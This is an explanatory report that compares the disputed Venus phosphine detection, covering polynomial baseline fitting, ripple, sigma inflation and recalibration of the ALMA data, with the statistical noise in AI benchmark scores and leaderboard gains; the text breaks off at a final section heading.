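# Weak-signal detection claims: the Venus phosphine line and single-measurement results in AI evaluation

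## Signals, noise and sigma in spectra and in test scores

Weak-signal detection is the problem of deciding whether a small effect in noisy data is real. Two analyses of the same observations of Venus gave very different answers. In September 2020, *Phosphine Gas in the Cloud Decks of Venus* (Greaves, Richards et al., 2020) reported a narrow dip in the planet's radio spectrum at the wavelength where phosphine (PH₃) absorbs. It put the dip's strength at up to about 15 sigma, or 15 times the typical size of the noise. On Earth, phosphine comes from human activity and microbes, so the team listed life among the possible sources. The strongest evidence came from ALMA, an array of radio antennas in Chile. A month later, *Re-analysis of the 267-GHz ALMA observations of Venus* (Snellen, Guzman-Ramirez et al., 2020) reported that reprocessing those observations gave a dip of about 2 sigma.

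Tests of artificial intelligence raise a similar problem. When a new version of a language model answers a few more questions correctly than the old one, someone has to decide whether the model improved or the gain was due to chance. This comparison is the report's own and does not come from the astronomers or the people who test AI systems.

### How a gas shows up in a spectrum

A molecule can rotate only at certain energies, and it absorbs radiation whose wavelength matches the step from one energy to the next. Phosphine's lowest step corresponds to a wavelength of 1.123 millimetres. Venus's deep, opaque atmosphere glows across the whole band, and astronomers call this smooth glow the continuum. Gas higher up absorbs a little of this glow at its own wavelength, leaving a dip called an absorption line. The planet's motion relative to Earth shifts the dip by an amount astronomers can calculate.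 They often plot such spectra in kilometres per second, with zero where a line from Venus should fall.

The usual measure of a line's strength is its line-to-continuum ratio, the depth of the dip divided by the brightness of the continuum. For the whole disc of Venus, Greaves's team measured a ratio of 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ with ALMA, so the dip removed about nine parts in 100,000 of the light. *Limits to dynamic range in GHz-THz single-dish planetary spectra* (Greaves 2024) gives a typical detection limit for lines in planetary spectra of about one part in 1,000, more than ten times the strength of the claimed line.

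No spectrum is flat at this level. In a single-dish telescope, some of the planet's light bounces off nearby surfaces and enters the receiver slightly late, which adds a wave called ripple to the spectrum. A surface at distance D produces a ripple that repeats every c/2D in frequency, where c is the speed of light, so a metal strut 50 centimetres away produces one that repeats every 300 megahertz. Brighter targets produce stronger ripple. In Science News' *Doubts over a ‘possible sign of life’ on Venus*, the NASA astrochemist Martin Cordiner compares the effect to being dazzled by a bright light. Ripples about as wide as the line are the worst, because a single trough then looks much like an absorption line.

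To measure the dip, astronomers must first estimate the spectral baseline, the curve that the spectrum would follow if the line were absent. They can't observe the baseline at the line itself, so they estimate it from the channels (narrow slices of frequency) on either side. In *Spectral Line Observations*, a lecture chapter for radio telescope users, Dwarakanath advises having at least as many channels without the line as with it. Astronomers fit a smooth curve, often a polynomial, to those outer channels, extend it across the line and subtract it from the spectrum. They leave the line out of the fit because, as Greaves and colleagues point out, a polynomial of high enough order will remove any line included in it.

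The astronomer has to judge how wide to make the gap and how flexible to make the curve. A stiff curve leaves ripple behind, while a flexible one follows every bump beside the gap and may take any shape inside it. The fit affects both the measured depth of the dip, because the curve sets the zero, and the estimated noise, because that estimate comes from the scatter left after subtraction. Snellen and colleagues attribute the 15 sigma to a twelfth-order polynomial that flattened the noise around the dip. They got 2 sigma with a third-order polynomial.

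### From sigma to probability

Sigma is the standard deviation of the noise, or how far the data typically stray from their average when no signal is present. Dividing the size of a signal by sigma gives the signal-to-noise ratio, so "a 5-sigma line" and "a signal-to-noise ratio of 5" mean the same thing. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) explains that particle physicists use the same ratio as a first approximation to the significance of a result.

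If the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, each value in sigma corresponds to a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a deviation at least as large. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives the conversion used for these figures, which count deviations in one direction only, such as dips but not peaks.

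| Size of the signal | Probability from noise alone | About one time in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.023 | 44 |
| 3 sigma | 0.0013 | 740 |
| 5 sigma | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million |
| 15 sigma | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ |

A p-value of 0.023 means that on a planet without phosphine, noise would produce a signal at least as strong as the one measured 2.3% of the time. It is not the probability that phosphine is absent, which also depends on how plausible phosphine was before the measurement. Grosso and colleagues make the related point that physicists often accept 3 sigma as evidence for a process that established theory predicts, but want 5 sigma for an unexpected particle.

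As the last row of the table shows, luck cannot explain a 15-sigma result. If such a result turns out to be wrong, either someone misestimated sigma or the noise did not behave as the conversion assumes.

One assumption is that the errors are independent. Ripple violates it because neighbouring channels rise and fall together, so ten channels in the same trough provide far less evidence than ten independent measurements. The conversion also requires a known noise distribution. A pure sine wave dips to 1.4 times its own standard deviation in every cycle, and a sawtooth wave to 1.7 times, so dips of that size are routine in a spectrum full of ripple. Snellen's group found that the distribution of their data had two humps, whereas a Gaussian has one. They concluded that nobody could attach a reliable probability to a 2 sigma feature in that spectrum, so the first row of the table does not apply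 to their result.

The remaining assumption is that the analyst chose the place to look before seeing the data. Suppose that noise reaches a given size at any one place with probability p. It stays below that size at one place with probability 1 − p, and at m independent places with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one false signal somewhere is then

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Greaves reports a 2.2-sigma dip near the phosphine wavelength in test data from the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope (JCMT) in Hawaii. Gaussian noise produces a dip that deep at a given position 1.4% of the time. The dip filled 2.5% of the spectrum, so there are about 40 positions where one could appear. With p = 0.014 and m = 40, the formula gives 0.43, meaning that nearly half of all spectra containing only noise would have a dip this deep somewhere. The 1.4% figure applies only if the phosphine wavelength was chosen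 beforehand. The same spectrum also contained a 2.9-sigma feature near its edge, where no one was looking for a signal.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and it is one reason for their 5-sigma convention. In a 1968 survey that Grosso and colleagues recount, the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was inspecting at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several 4-sigma bumps every year, but a 5-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld added that a bump of 2 or 3 sigma could grow to 4 or 5 through choices made after seeing the data: "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". Such choices are also searches and should be included in m, but their number is usually unknown. This is why *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) recommends that analysts fix the procedure in advance.

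Agreement between two instruments is less reassuring than it sounds. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a case in which both large detectors at CERN, near Geneva, recorded a signal near the same energy, one at 3.9 sigma and the other at 3.4. The signal disappeared with more data.

### The noise in a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. The tasks can be whole jobs: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the test's makers could have used. The score then estimates how the system would do on the whole pool, and like any estimate from a sample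 it has a sigma of its own, the standard error. For answers that are simply right or wrong it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the score and n the number of questions.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of the public ranking for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 systems shared first place with 79.2%, or 396 tasks solved. The standard error of that score is √(0.792 × 0.208/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 75.6% to 82.8%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same formula for the mathematics tests of the MathArena platform. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions. On a test of 30 questions, the same score would have a standard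 error of 7.4 points.

A claimed gain is a difference between two noisy scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points, though comparing the systems question by question and repeating the runs can reduce it. During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and the median rise was 0.8 points. That is four tasks out of 500, or about a third of one sigma if the errors are independent.

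The look-elsewhere effect also inflates the top scores in a ranking. Picking the highest of 173 noisy scores selects for good luck as well as ability. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' scores, and 7 of the 13 record-breaking gains of 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping the questions secret would not help, because this inflation comes from sampling noise, not from systems having seen the test.

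Test answers, like the data points in a spectrum, are not always independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

People also disagree, often without noticing, about what the error bar is for. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula suits the wider universe but gives too large an error for the fixed set, where the choice of questions is not a source of chance. Most claims about ability concern the wider universe, and the evidence that one model would do better there can be weak even when the two differ clearly on the benchmark itself.

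The word "baseline" has three meanings in these literatures. In spectroscopy it is the curve under the line, called the spectral baseline here. Astronomers who use arrays also use it for the distance between two antennas, called the antenna spacing here. Snellen's paper uses the word in both senses. In AI research a baseline is the older or rival model used as the reference for measuring a gain, and one of Miller's tables has a column with that heading. That model's result is called the comparison score here.

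### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The standard error covers only random error, which changes from one measurement to the next and shrinks with averaging. Systematic error stays the same when the measurement is repeated in the same way. In Dwarakanath's example, a telescope's response is wrong by 1% and the continuum has a strength of 10 units, so no line weaker than 0.1 units is detectable until the astronomer subtracts the continuum. Observing for longer would only measure that error more precisely. Contamination, where a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, is also a systematic error. Using ten times as many contaminated questions would narrow the error bar around a score that is still too high.

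Systematic error is hard to express in sigma because it may not show up in the scatter of the data. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* warns that a 3-sigma effect may be nothing if the analyst's sigma is several times too small. To find such errors, analysts have to change the measurement or test the procedure itself.

A null test runs the full procedure where no signal can exist and measures how often it still finds one at least as strong as the signal claimed. That rate is the false-alarm probability. Greaves moved a polynomial fit through about 1,750 positions in a JCMT spectrum and found a dozen false candidates, none of which survived closer inspection. The positions overlap, however, so this is weaker evidence than 1,750 independent trials would be. The band has room for only about 194 separate windows, and by the formula above, zero false lines in 194 independent trials is still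 compatible with a false-alarm probability of 1.5%. The equivalent test for a benchmark is to score one model twice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, notes that the two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

An injection test adds a signal of known size to the data and checks whether the procedure recovers it. When Greaves added artificial lines of sulphuric acid vapour to the JCMT data, the cleaning that removed the ripple also removed about two-thirds of the lines' depth. An astronomer who sees no line can use that loss to calculate an upper limit, the largest signal that could be present but missed. For sulphuric acid, the limit was about 3 parts per billion, assuming a real line would lose the same proportion of its depth as the artificial ones.

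### Three questions about a claimed signal

To assess a detection claim, we need to know whether the signal is there, what causes it, and what it means. *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (Meadows, Graham and colleagues, 2022) expands these into five questions for astrobiology. The first two are whether the signal is authentic and whether its discoverers have identified it correctly, and the other three concern whether life produced it. For Venus, the first question is whether the dip in the spectrum is real or an artefact of ripple and curve fitting. The second is whether phosphine or another gas causes the dip, and the main alternative is sulphur dioxide. Whether the phosphine comes from microbes or unknown chemistry matters only once those two questions are settled. A sigma value bears only on the first question, because even a very high one cannot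 distinguish between two gases that absorb at the same wavelength.

With an AI system, the first question is whether a gain in scores exceeds the noise. If it does, the cause may be the new training method, a different prompt, a faster machine or contamination. Even a real gain with a known cause may be weak evidence of how the system would do outside the test. Meadows and colleagues wanted high certainty about detection and identification before scientists put much effort into interpretation, partly because interpretation involves many more disciplines and sometimes whole space missions.

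## The 15-sigma phosphine line in the 2019 ALMA data

Greaves and colleagues used ALMA to check a possible phosphine dip they had seen with the JCMT in 2017. The signal-to-noise ratio of that dip ranged from about 3 to 7 depending on how they processed the spectrum. ALMA observed Venus with 44 antennas on 5 March 2019, and the 15-sigma figure comes from those data. Snellen's team also found a dip in the ALMA data, so the two teams disagree mainly about what noise level to compare it with.

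### From the antennas to the line

An array such as ALMA combines the signals from pairs of antennas. Pairs close together respond mainly to large, smooth structures, while widely separated pairs pick out fine detail. Venus was a large and very bright target, about 15 arcseconds across (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the closest pairs produced the worst ripple. The team tried discarding data from all pairs closer than a set limit, tested limits from 20 to 50 metres, and settled on 33 metres. A lower limit left more ripple, and a higher one discarded so much data that random noise became the bigger problem.

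The cut also removed much of any real signal from gas spread smoothly over the planet. When the team simulated a patch of absorbing gas 8 arcseconds wide, 80 to 90% of the line signal was lost with the cut, compared with 37.5% without it. The measured line-to-continuum ratio of 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ was therefore a lower limit. If phosphine were as evenly spread as the planet's glow, the true ratio would be 4.9 × 10⁻⁴.

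Ripple remained even so, and its shape changed from one point on the disc to the next. The team averaged the spectra over strips running from one side of the planet to the other, where the ripples partly cancelled. Strips in the other direction did not work, because the spectra changed noticeably when the team moved a boundary by less than the resolution of the image. The team then treated each averaged spectrum as follows:

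1. Cut out a band 80 km/s wide, centred on the phosphine frequency.
2. Mask the central part (leave it out of the fit), 5 km/s on each side.
3. Fit a 12th-order polynomial to the remaining 70 km/s.
4. Subtract the polynomial from the whole band, including the masked part, where the curve is only an interpolation.

The team chose the order by trial. An 11th-order curve left more noise, and a 14th-order one was no better. The team chose the width of the mask from test regions where the line was clearly visible, then used that width everywhere. Neither choice is unusual in radio astronomy, but both relied on the data the team was about to measure.

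In the table of results, a minus sign in the second column means absorption, and zero velocity again marks the line's expected position.

| Area of the disc | Line-to-continuum ratio (10⁻⁴) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Velocity after 12th-order fit (km/s) | Velocity after straight-line fit (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole planet | −0.87 ± 0.11 | 13.3 | +0.7 ± 0.3 | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Mid-latitudes (15–60°) | −1.26 ± 0.14 | 14.5 | +0.7 ± 0.3 | +0.4 ± 0.3 |
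| Equator (within 15°) | −0.39 ± 0.14 | 5.0 | +0.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| Poles (above 60°) | no line; 3-sigma limit of −0.29 | | | |

The 15-sigma figure is the mid-latitude result, rounded up. The team drew the borders between zones to make the contrast in line depth as large as possible, so the figure is high partly because of how they chose the zones. The whole-planet figure of 13.3 is a fairer summary. The dip was 0.87/0.11 = 7.9 times the noise in its deepest bin, a slice of spectrum 1.1 km/s wide, and adding up the nine or so bins inside the mask raised the ratio to 13.3. That increase assumes that the errors in different bins are independent, but they are not, because ripple in the spectrum correlates them.

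### The case for a robust line

Greaves and colleagues gave four reasons for calling the detection robust:

- Two independent telescopes had recorded absorption of comparable depth.
- The line's measured properties stayed consistent when the team processed the data in different ways.
- When the team overlaid the spectra from the two telescopes, no other convincing dip appeared in both.
- No other known gas was a reasonable candidate at that frequency, sulphur dioxide being the main rival.

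The agreement in depth is weaker evidence than it seems because, once the team allowed for the missing antenna spacings, any JCMT value between about 0.9 and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ would have counted as agreement. The actual value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The overlay is a better argument because the team made it before the final polynomial fit, so the 12th-order curve does not affect it. How much it supports the detection depends on whether the JCMT dip is real.

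The team also made several checks on the ALMA data alone. It found a line of deuterated water, a gas known to exist on Venus, with about the expected shape and strength. This shows that the processing could recover a real line, but doesn't rule out that it could also produce a false one. The team also processed the data for Jupiter's moon Callisto, the calibration source, in a similar way and saw no absorption. The dip is therefore specific to the Venus observations, but it may not come from the planet's atmosphere, because a ripple caused by the size and brightness of Venus would also be missing from the Callisto data.

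The most relevant check was a null test, in which the team repeated the processing with the masked region moved 400 channels (about 27 km/s) to either side. They found only narrow artefacts, about half as wide as the claimed line and with about 18% of its total signal. This was the right kind of test, but it had only two trials. A procedure that produced a strong false line half the time would pass both trials one time in four.

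### How a masked fit can inflate sigma values

A 12th-order polynomial has 13 adjustable coefficients and can change direction up to 11 times. In Physics World's *Controversy erupts among astronomers over whether phosphine really was discovered on Venus*, the astrophysicist Mark Thompson of the University of Hertfordshire recalled John von Neumann's joke that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant" and with a fifth make it wiggle its trunk. Thompson worried that the polynomial fit itself might have produced the phosphine line.

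The problem comes from combining such a flexible curve with a mask. Outside the mask, the curve follows the ripple, so subtracting it leaves the spectrum nearly flat. Inside the mask, the curve has no data to follow and runs smoothly from one edge to the other. If the ripple happens to have a trough there, the subtraction can leave that trough in place. The astronomer then divides the depth of the trough by a sigma estimated from the flattened part of the spectrum. The ratio is larger than before because the subtraction has reduced sigma without making the trough shallower.

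The published figures show roughly how large the effect is. Snellen and colleagues subtracted a third-order polynomial and found a scatter of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per bin. Greaves and colleagues subtracted a 12th-order polynomial and reported 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for bins of the same width. A dip of 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ is 2.5 sigma by the first figure and 7.9 sigma by the second. Adding up the bins then raises the 7.9 to the published 13.3 sigma.

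This comparison is rough because the two teams' spectra differ. Snellen's team left out the edge of the planet's disc, where ripple was strongest, and used an updated version of the script. It also measured a continuum of 12.8 janskys per beam (a unit of radio brightness), while Greaves's team had reported 16.1. Snellen's team scaled its spectrum down by the ratio of these values to compare the two directly. If the scatter of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ needs the same scaling, it becomes 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the 12th-order fit reduced sigma by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.2.

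Either factor is too large to come from random noise. The 70 km/s outside the mask contain about 64 bins, and fitting 13 coefficients to 64 independent values reduces their scatter by only about 11%. Nearly all the reduction must therefore have come from removing smooth structure, in this case ripple.

A simple model shows what this does to an ordinary trough. Suppose that the larger scatter, 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, combines random noise of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a regular sine wave. Their variances add, so the wave has a standard deviation of √(3.5² − 1.1²) × 10⁻⁵ = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, and its troughs are √2 times as deep, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Before the flexible fit, each trough is a 1.3-sigma feature. Suppose also that a trough 10 km/s wide falls exactly inside the mask and that the fitted curve runs straight across it at the average level. After the subtraction, its deepest bin is at 4.7/1.1 = 4.3 sigma, and adding up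 nine bins gives about 8 sigma.

The real ripple was less regular than a sine wave. The fitted curve could also have sagged into the trough, leaving a shallower dip, or bulged above it, leaving a deeper one. So the model doesn't establish how the Venus dip arose, but it does show that a feature repeating across the spectrum can produce a figure well above 5 sigma.

Masked fitting can still be legitimate. If a curve fitted outside the mask correctly predicts the ripple inside it, subtracting the curve removes the ripple there too, and the smaller sigma is the right one to use. The whole claim therefore depends on how accurate that prediction is.

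### Snellen's reanalysis

Snellen and colleagues downloaded the raw data and first reproduced the published result with the scripts that Greaves's team had released. They found a similar dip, slightly off-centre, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 18. The original calculation was therefore repeatable, and any error lay in the method.

Next they ran their own null test. They searched the spectrum by eye for other features within 60 km/s of the phosphine frequency and applied the same masked 12th-order fit to each. At least five came out above 10 sigma, three in absorption and two in emission. The team found no plausible molecule to explain any of them.

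The third-order fit that gave 2 sigma follows only the broad curvature of the spectrum. With no polynomial, the significance was about 1 sigma. The drop from 18 to 2 sigma somewhat overstates the polynomial's effect, because the paper describes smoothing the spectrum over seven bins for the first figure but mentions no smoothing for the second. Because the noise is two-humped, even the 2-sigma figure can't be reliably converted into a probability.

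Snellen's team then processed the data with all antenna spacings, and again with only those above 20, 33 or 50 metres. The signal from a Venus-sized disc passes through a minimum at each of these limits. With all the data, or with the 20-metre limit, a dip appeared near the expected position, but several other features in the spectrum were larger. With the 50-metre limit, there was no central dip. Only the 33-metre limit gave a 2-sigma result, and the team concluded that this choice had maximised any potential signal.

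That pattern is suspicious, but a real line could produce it too. Shorter spacings add ripple that could hide a faint line, and a limit of 50 metres removes even more of the signal from smoothly spread gas. Greaves's team had also justified 33 metres without referring to the line, as a balance between ripple and random noise. The test does show that the significance depended heavily on a setting chosen after the team had the data, and the quoted sigma did not account for that.

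Two further checks carry little weight. Snellen and colleagues found no convincing phosphine signal in the earlier or later half of the observations, or in any quadrant of the disc. But if the noise were random, a real 2-sigma line would fall to about 1.4 sigma in half the data and 1 sigma in a quarter, so failing to detect it would not be surprising.

Snellen's team produced the five false lines by picking out features that were already visible and centring the mask on each. This shows that the procedure can turn ripple into a line of more than 10 sigma. It does not give a false-alarm probability, which is how often that would happen at a single frequency chosen in advance.

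### Did the critics use the method correctly?

In *On the Robustness of Phosphine Signatures in Venus' Clouds*, Greaves, Bains and colleagues (2020) replied by accusing their critics of confusing testing a hypothesis with generating one. Their team had predicted where phosphine should appear, rather than searching a spectrum for dips and then looking for a molecule to match. A false line would therefore need to be in the right place, be a dip rather than a peak, and have a plausible width.

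The argument has some force, and Snellen's results allow a rough estimate of how much. They include three false absorption lines in a range of 120 km/s. If such lines fall at random, the chance of one landing within 0.7 km/s of the phosphine frequency, as close as the measured line, is about 3 × 1.4/120, or 3.5%. That is equivalent to about 1.8 sigma, far below 15. Even this may overstate the evidence for phosphine, because the team calculated the line's velocity using only the central 10 km/s, so the result was bound to be fairly close to zero.

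The width of the line is similarly weak evidence. Greaves, Richards and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of Spectra of Phosphine in Venus' Clouds*, pointed out that the ripples in the original data were about 10 km/s wide, while the line was 4 to 5 km/s wide. But the fit forces the spectrum towards zero everywhere outside the mask, so anything left inside looks narrower than the mask. In the JCMT spectrum, the fitted width of the line grew from 2.8 to 8.2 km/s as the team widened the mask from 2 to 8 km/s on each side.

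The more technical part of the reply concerned the order of the polynomial. Greaves and colleagues follow a rule that a spectrum with N bumps, counting both peaks and troughs, needs a polynomial of order N + 1. A single bump, for example, needs a parabola, which is of order 2. Bumps behind the mask do not count. If the mask covers a fraction Z of the band and the ripple is regular, the right order is therefore

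1 + (1 − Z)N.

Greaves and colleagues say that a polynomial of too low an order hides real lines and one of too high an order creates false ones. They say Snellen's test bands contained only three to five bumps. The rule called for polynomials of order 4 to 6 in those bands, but Snellen's team had used order 12 throughout.

The December 2020 reply added that half of Snellen's examples included frequencies at which ALMA had recorded nothing. A quick calculation supports this. The recorded band reached about 66 km/s on either side of the phosphine frequency, so a window 80 km/s wide extends past the data if its centre is more than 26 km/s away, and Snellen's search extended to 60 km/s. A polynomial can swing wildly where it has no data to fit. A careful user of the method would therefore produce fewer than the five false lines counted. Perhaps two or three of the five avoid the objection about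 missing data, though not necessarily the one about excess order.

The rule supports the original fit less well. An order of 12 implies 11 bumps in the 70 km/s outside the mask, or one every 6.4 km/s, but the 2021 reply describes ripples about 10 km/s wide. Only about seven regular peaks and troughs of that width would fit in the same space, which implies order 8. Irregular ripples might explain the difference, but counting bumps in a noisy spectrum clearly involves judgement.

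The rule also applies only outside the mask, where there are data to fit. A polynomial of the correct order flattens that part of the spectrum as well as possible, which minimizes sigma, but it may not remove the ripple inside the mask. An analyst could follow the rule exactly and still leave a trough there.

Greaves and colleagues also argued in 2021 that the high order had not mattered, because their original table showed "equivalent results" with a straight line fitted just beside the dip. The table supports this only in part, because for the straight-line fit it gives the dip's velocity but no depth or signal-to-noise ratio. The dip stayed at the same velocity, which is evidence that the 12th-order curve did not create it, and Snellen's team had found a dip there too. But a straight line drawn between the two shoulders of a ripple trough would also leave a dip at that velocity. The reply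 needed to show a high signal-to-noise ratio without the flexible curve. The closest result in the original paper came from a check on ALMA data recorded at the same time with a wider band. A straight-line fit to those data left a dip about 50% deeper, but Greaves and colleagues described its significance as only modest.

Another of their objections to the 2-sigma figure is stronger. Snellen's team treated ripple as random noise, but a regular wave is partly predictable, so a narrow dip that interrupts it can stand out even if the dip is no deeper than the wave's troughs. In an example based on the JCMT data, Greaves and colleagues calculated that a dip of 3 sigma by Snellen's measure was 4.8 sigma when compared with the uncertainty in the wave pattern. The 2-sigma figure could therefore be an underestimate for ALMA as well, but showing this would require knowing the wave pattern at the phosphine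 frequency, which nobody knew for the original ALMA data.

### An assumption that "now appears invalid"

Greaves's team conceded the central point fairly quickly. In November 2020, replying to a different group of critics, Greaves, Richards and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Re-analysis of Phosphine in Venus' Clouds* that their method assumed the ripple on top of the line resembled the ripple elsewhere in the band, and that this assumption "now appears invalid". In the December reply, the team acknowledged that the original ALMA feature overestimated the amount of phosphine, and in April 2021 they repeated that the assumption appeared invalid.

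They offered two possible reasons, one of which was a fault in the calibration. In a notice about the data, ALMA attributed the ripple to minor software issues combined with the set-up of the Venus observations. Greaves and colleagues explained that the standard procedure averaged the Callisto data in blocks of 4 megahertz, which could introduce a faint zigzag into the spectrum. At this frequency, 4 megahertz corresponds to 4.5 km/s, close to the 4.1 km/s width of the claimed line.

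The other possible reason was that the centre of a band can behave abnormally when astronomers tune both a narrow and a wide band to the same frequency. Greaves's team had tuned both to the phosphine frequency. If this produced the dip, it appeared at the expected position because the team had centred the bands there. It would also explain why the original null test found no false line, because moving the mask 27 km/s to either side tested the procedure on ordinary ripple, away from the abnormal centre.

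This invalidates the 15-sigma figure. It was the size of a dip divided by the noise in a different part of the spectrum, and Greaves and her colleagues no longer believe that the two parts were comparable. Their complaints about Snellen's null test are largely justified, but the case against the 15-sigma figure does not depend on those five false lines. They also took the success of a 12th-order polynomial in the later recalibration as support for their original choice of order. In that work, however, they applied the polynomial when calibrating the raw signals, before making any image, and they stopped fitting polynomials to the finished spectra. They said one advantage of this change was that it helps remove subjective bias about how a spectrum ought to look.

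Snellen's 2 sigma result is also not evidence that phosphine is absent. With a scatter of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, a line would have to be deeper than about 10 × 10⁻⁵ to reach 3 sigma in a single bin. The claimed line was 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ deep, so a real line of that strength could have gone unnoticed in the ripple. The data as first released could neither establish the line nor rule it out, whichever polynomial was used.

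*The Venusian Chronicles* (2025) still cites the original signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 sigma as "undeniable evidence" of phosphine absorption. *The science case for an in-situ measurement platform in the Venus clouds* (2026) calls the observations "controversial" and proposes to measure the gas directly with a mass spectrometer in the clouds.

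## The same ALMA data after recalibration

ALMA released a corrected version of its Venus data in November 2020, and astronomers disagreed about that version too. In April 2021, Greaves and colleagues reported a phosphine line of 5.4 sigma for the whole planet. Villanueva, Cordiner and colleagues analysed the data in three ways and found no line. Their paper, *No evidence of phosphine in the atmosphere of Venus by independent analyses* (2020, last revised July 2021), set an upper limit on phosphine of 1 part per billion (ppb).

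### Calibrating Venus with Callisto

A radio telescope is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others, so a raw spectrum has slopes and bumps that come from the instrument. To remove them, astronomers observe a reference object whose true spectrum they can model, a step called bandpass calibration. If C is the recorded spectrum of the reference object and M is the model, the instrument's response is C/M. Dividing the recorded spectrum of the target, V, by that response gives

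corrected spectrum = V × M/C.

An error of one part in 10,000 in the response at some frequency therefore produces a false bump or dip of the same relative size in the spectrum of Venus, about the depth of the claimed phosphine line. A single narrow channel of the reference data is too noisy for that precision, so astronomers average neighbouring channels or fit a smooth curve through them.

Weather and the antenna layout restricted when Greaves's team could observe, which left few reference objects. The team chose Callisto as the brightest available. Callisto needs a full model, unlike the quasars (the bright cores of distant galaxies) that ALMA normally uses. Greaves and colleagues explain that inserting such a model was not standard practice at ALMA in 2019. As a result, the scripts applied the Callisto model wrongly, which set the flux scale (the conversion to units of brightness) too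 high and added strong ripple. The ripple did more harm, because a wrong flux scale changes the line and the continuum by the same factor and doesn't affect their ratio.

Villanueva's group found the fault in September and October 2020, while working through the scripts that Greaves's team had published. The spectrum changed substantially depending on how they handled the bandpass, particularly when they switched on a software setting for the Callisto model. They told ALMA's North American science centre. ALMA then removed the data from its public archive and announced a recalibrated version on 17 November. The new scripts inserted the model properly, corrected the flux scale and fitted a smooth polynomial to the Callisto data. The earlier scripts had averaged that data in blocks, which added a faint zigzag.

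Akins, Lincowski and colleagues (2021), in *Complications in the ALMA Detection of Phosphine at Venus*, tested the fault's effect by processing the data with both the old and the new calibration. After a 12th-order fit to the spectrum, the old calibration left a distinct dip at the phosphine frequency, but the new one did not. With either calibration, they could not find the line in the wider band that ALMA had recorded at the same time, where Greaves's team had also reported it. Most of the original dip therefore came from the calibration, but the data might still contain a much weaker line.

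### Two readings of the corrected data

In November 2020 Greaves's team reported a whole-planet line of 4.8 sigma in the recalibrated data, with a line-to-continuum ratio of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a quarter of the original figure. The 5.4 sigma result of April 2021 came from bandpass self-calibration, which uses Venus itself as the reference object. The team modelled the instrument's response with a 12th-order polynomial and subtracted no polynomial from the extracted spectrum. Two simpler methods gave 4.8 and 4.5 sigma for a belt around the equator. Greaves, Rimmer and colleagues (2021) later raised the figure to 7.7 sigma in *Low levels of sulphur dioxide contamination of Venusian phosphine spectra*, using about half of the disc.

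Villanueva's three analyses came from groups at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the University of California, Berkeley, and the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO). The Goddard group used all of ALMA's new scripts. The Berkeley group stopped using them after the initial calibration because one of the later steps, which adjusts the signal strength to match a model, can cause problems for large bright objects. The NRAO group did much the same with different software, and calibrated on Callisto a second time.

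| Analysis | Antenna spacings | Part of the disc | Calibration polynomial | Polynomial subtracted later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and colleagues, April 2021 | 33 m and over | whole | 12th order | none | 5.4 sigma |
| Villanueva and colleagues, Goddard | all | whole | 3rd order | 6th order | no line |
| Villanueva and colleagues, Berkeley | all | whole | 3rd order | 2nd order | no line |
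| Villanueva and colleagues, NRAO | 33 m and over | whole | 3rd order | 2nd order | no line |
| Akins and colleagues | tried both | whole, and zones of latitude | 3rd order | 1st order | no line |
| Greaves and colleagues, later paper | 33 m and over | 49% | ALMA's release | 6th order | 7.7 sigma |

All three of Villanueva's groups began with the same ALMA calibration script. Their agreement is good evidence that the later steps and choice of software made little difference, but weaker evidence that the calibration was right.

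The two sides' results also conflict less than "5.4 sigma" and "no line" suggest. In November 2020, Greaves's team put the whole-planet line at about 1 ppb with a significance of 4.8 sigma, which implies a sigma of about 0.21 ppb. Villanueva's limit of 1 ppb is a 3-sigma limit, so one sigma is about 0.33 ppb, and a real line of 1 ppb would have measured below 3 sigma about half the time. Much of the dispute about the whole-planet line is therefore over whether the noise in Greaves's spectrum was as low as 0.21 ppb.

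### Did the critics keep the noisy antenna pairs?

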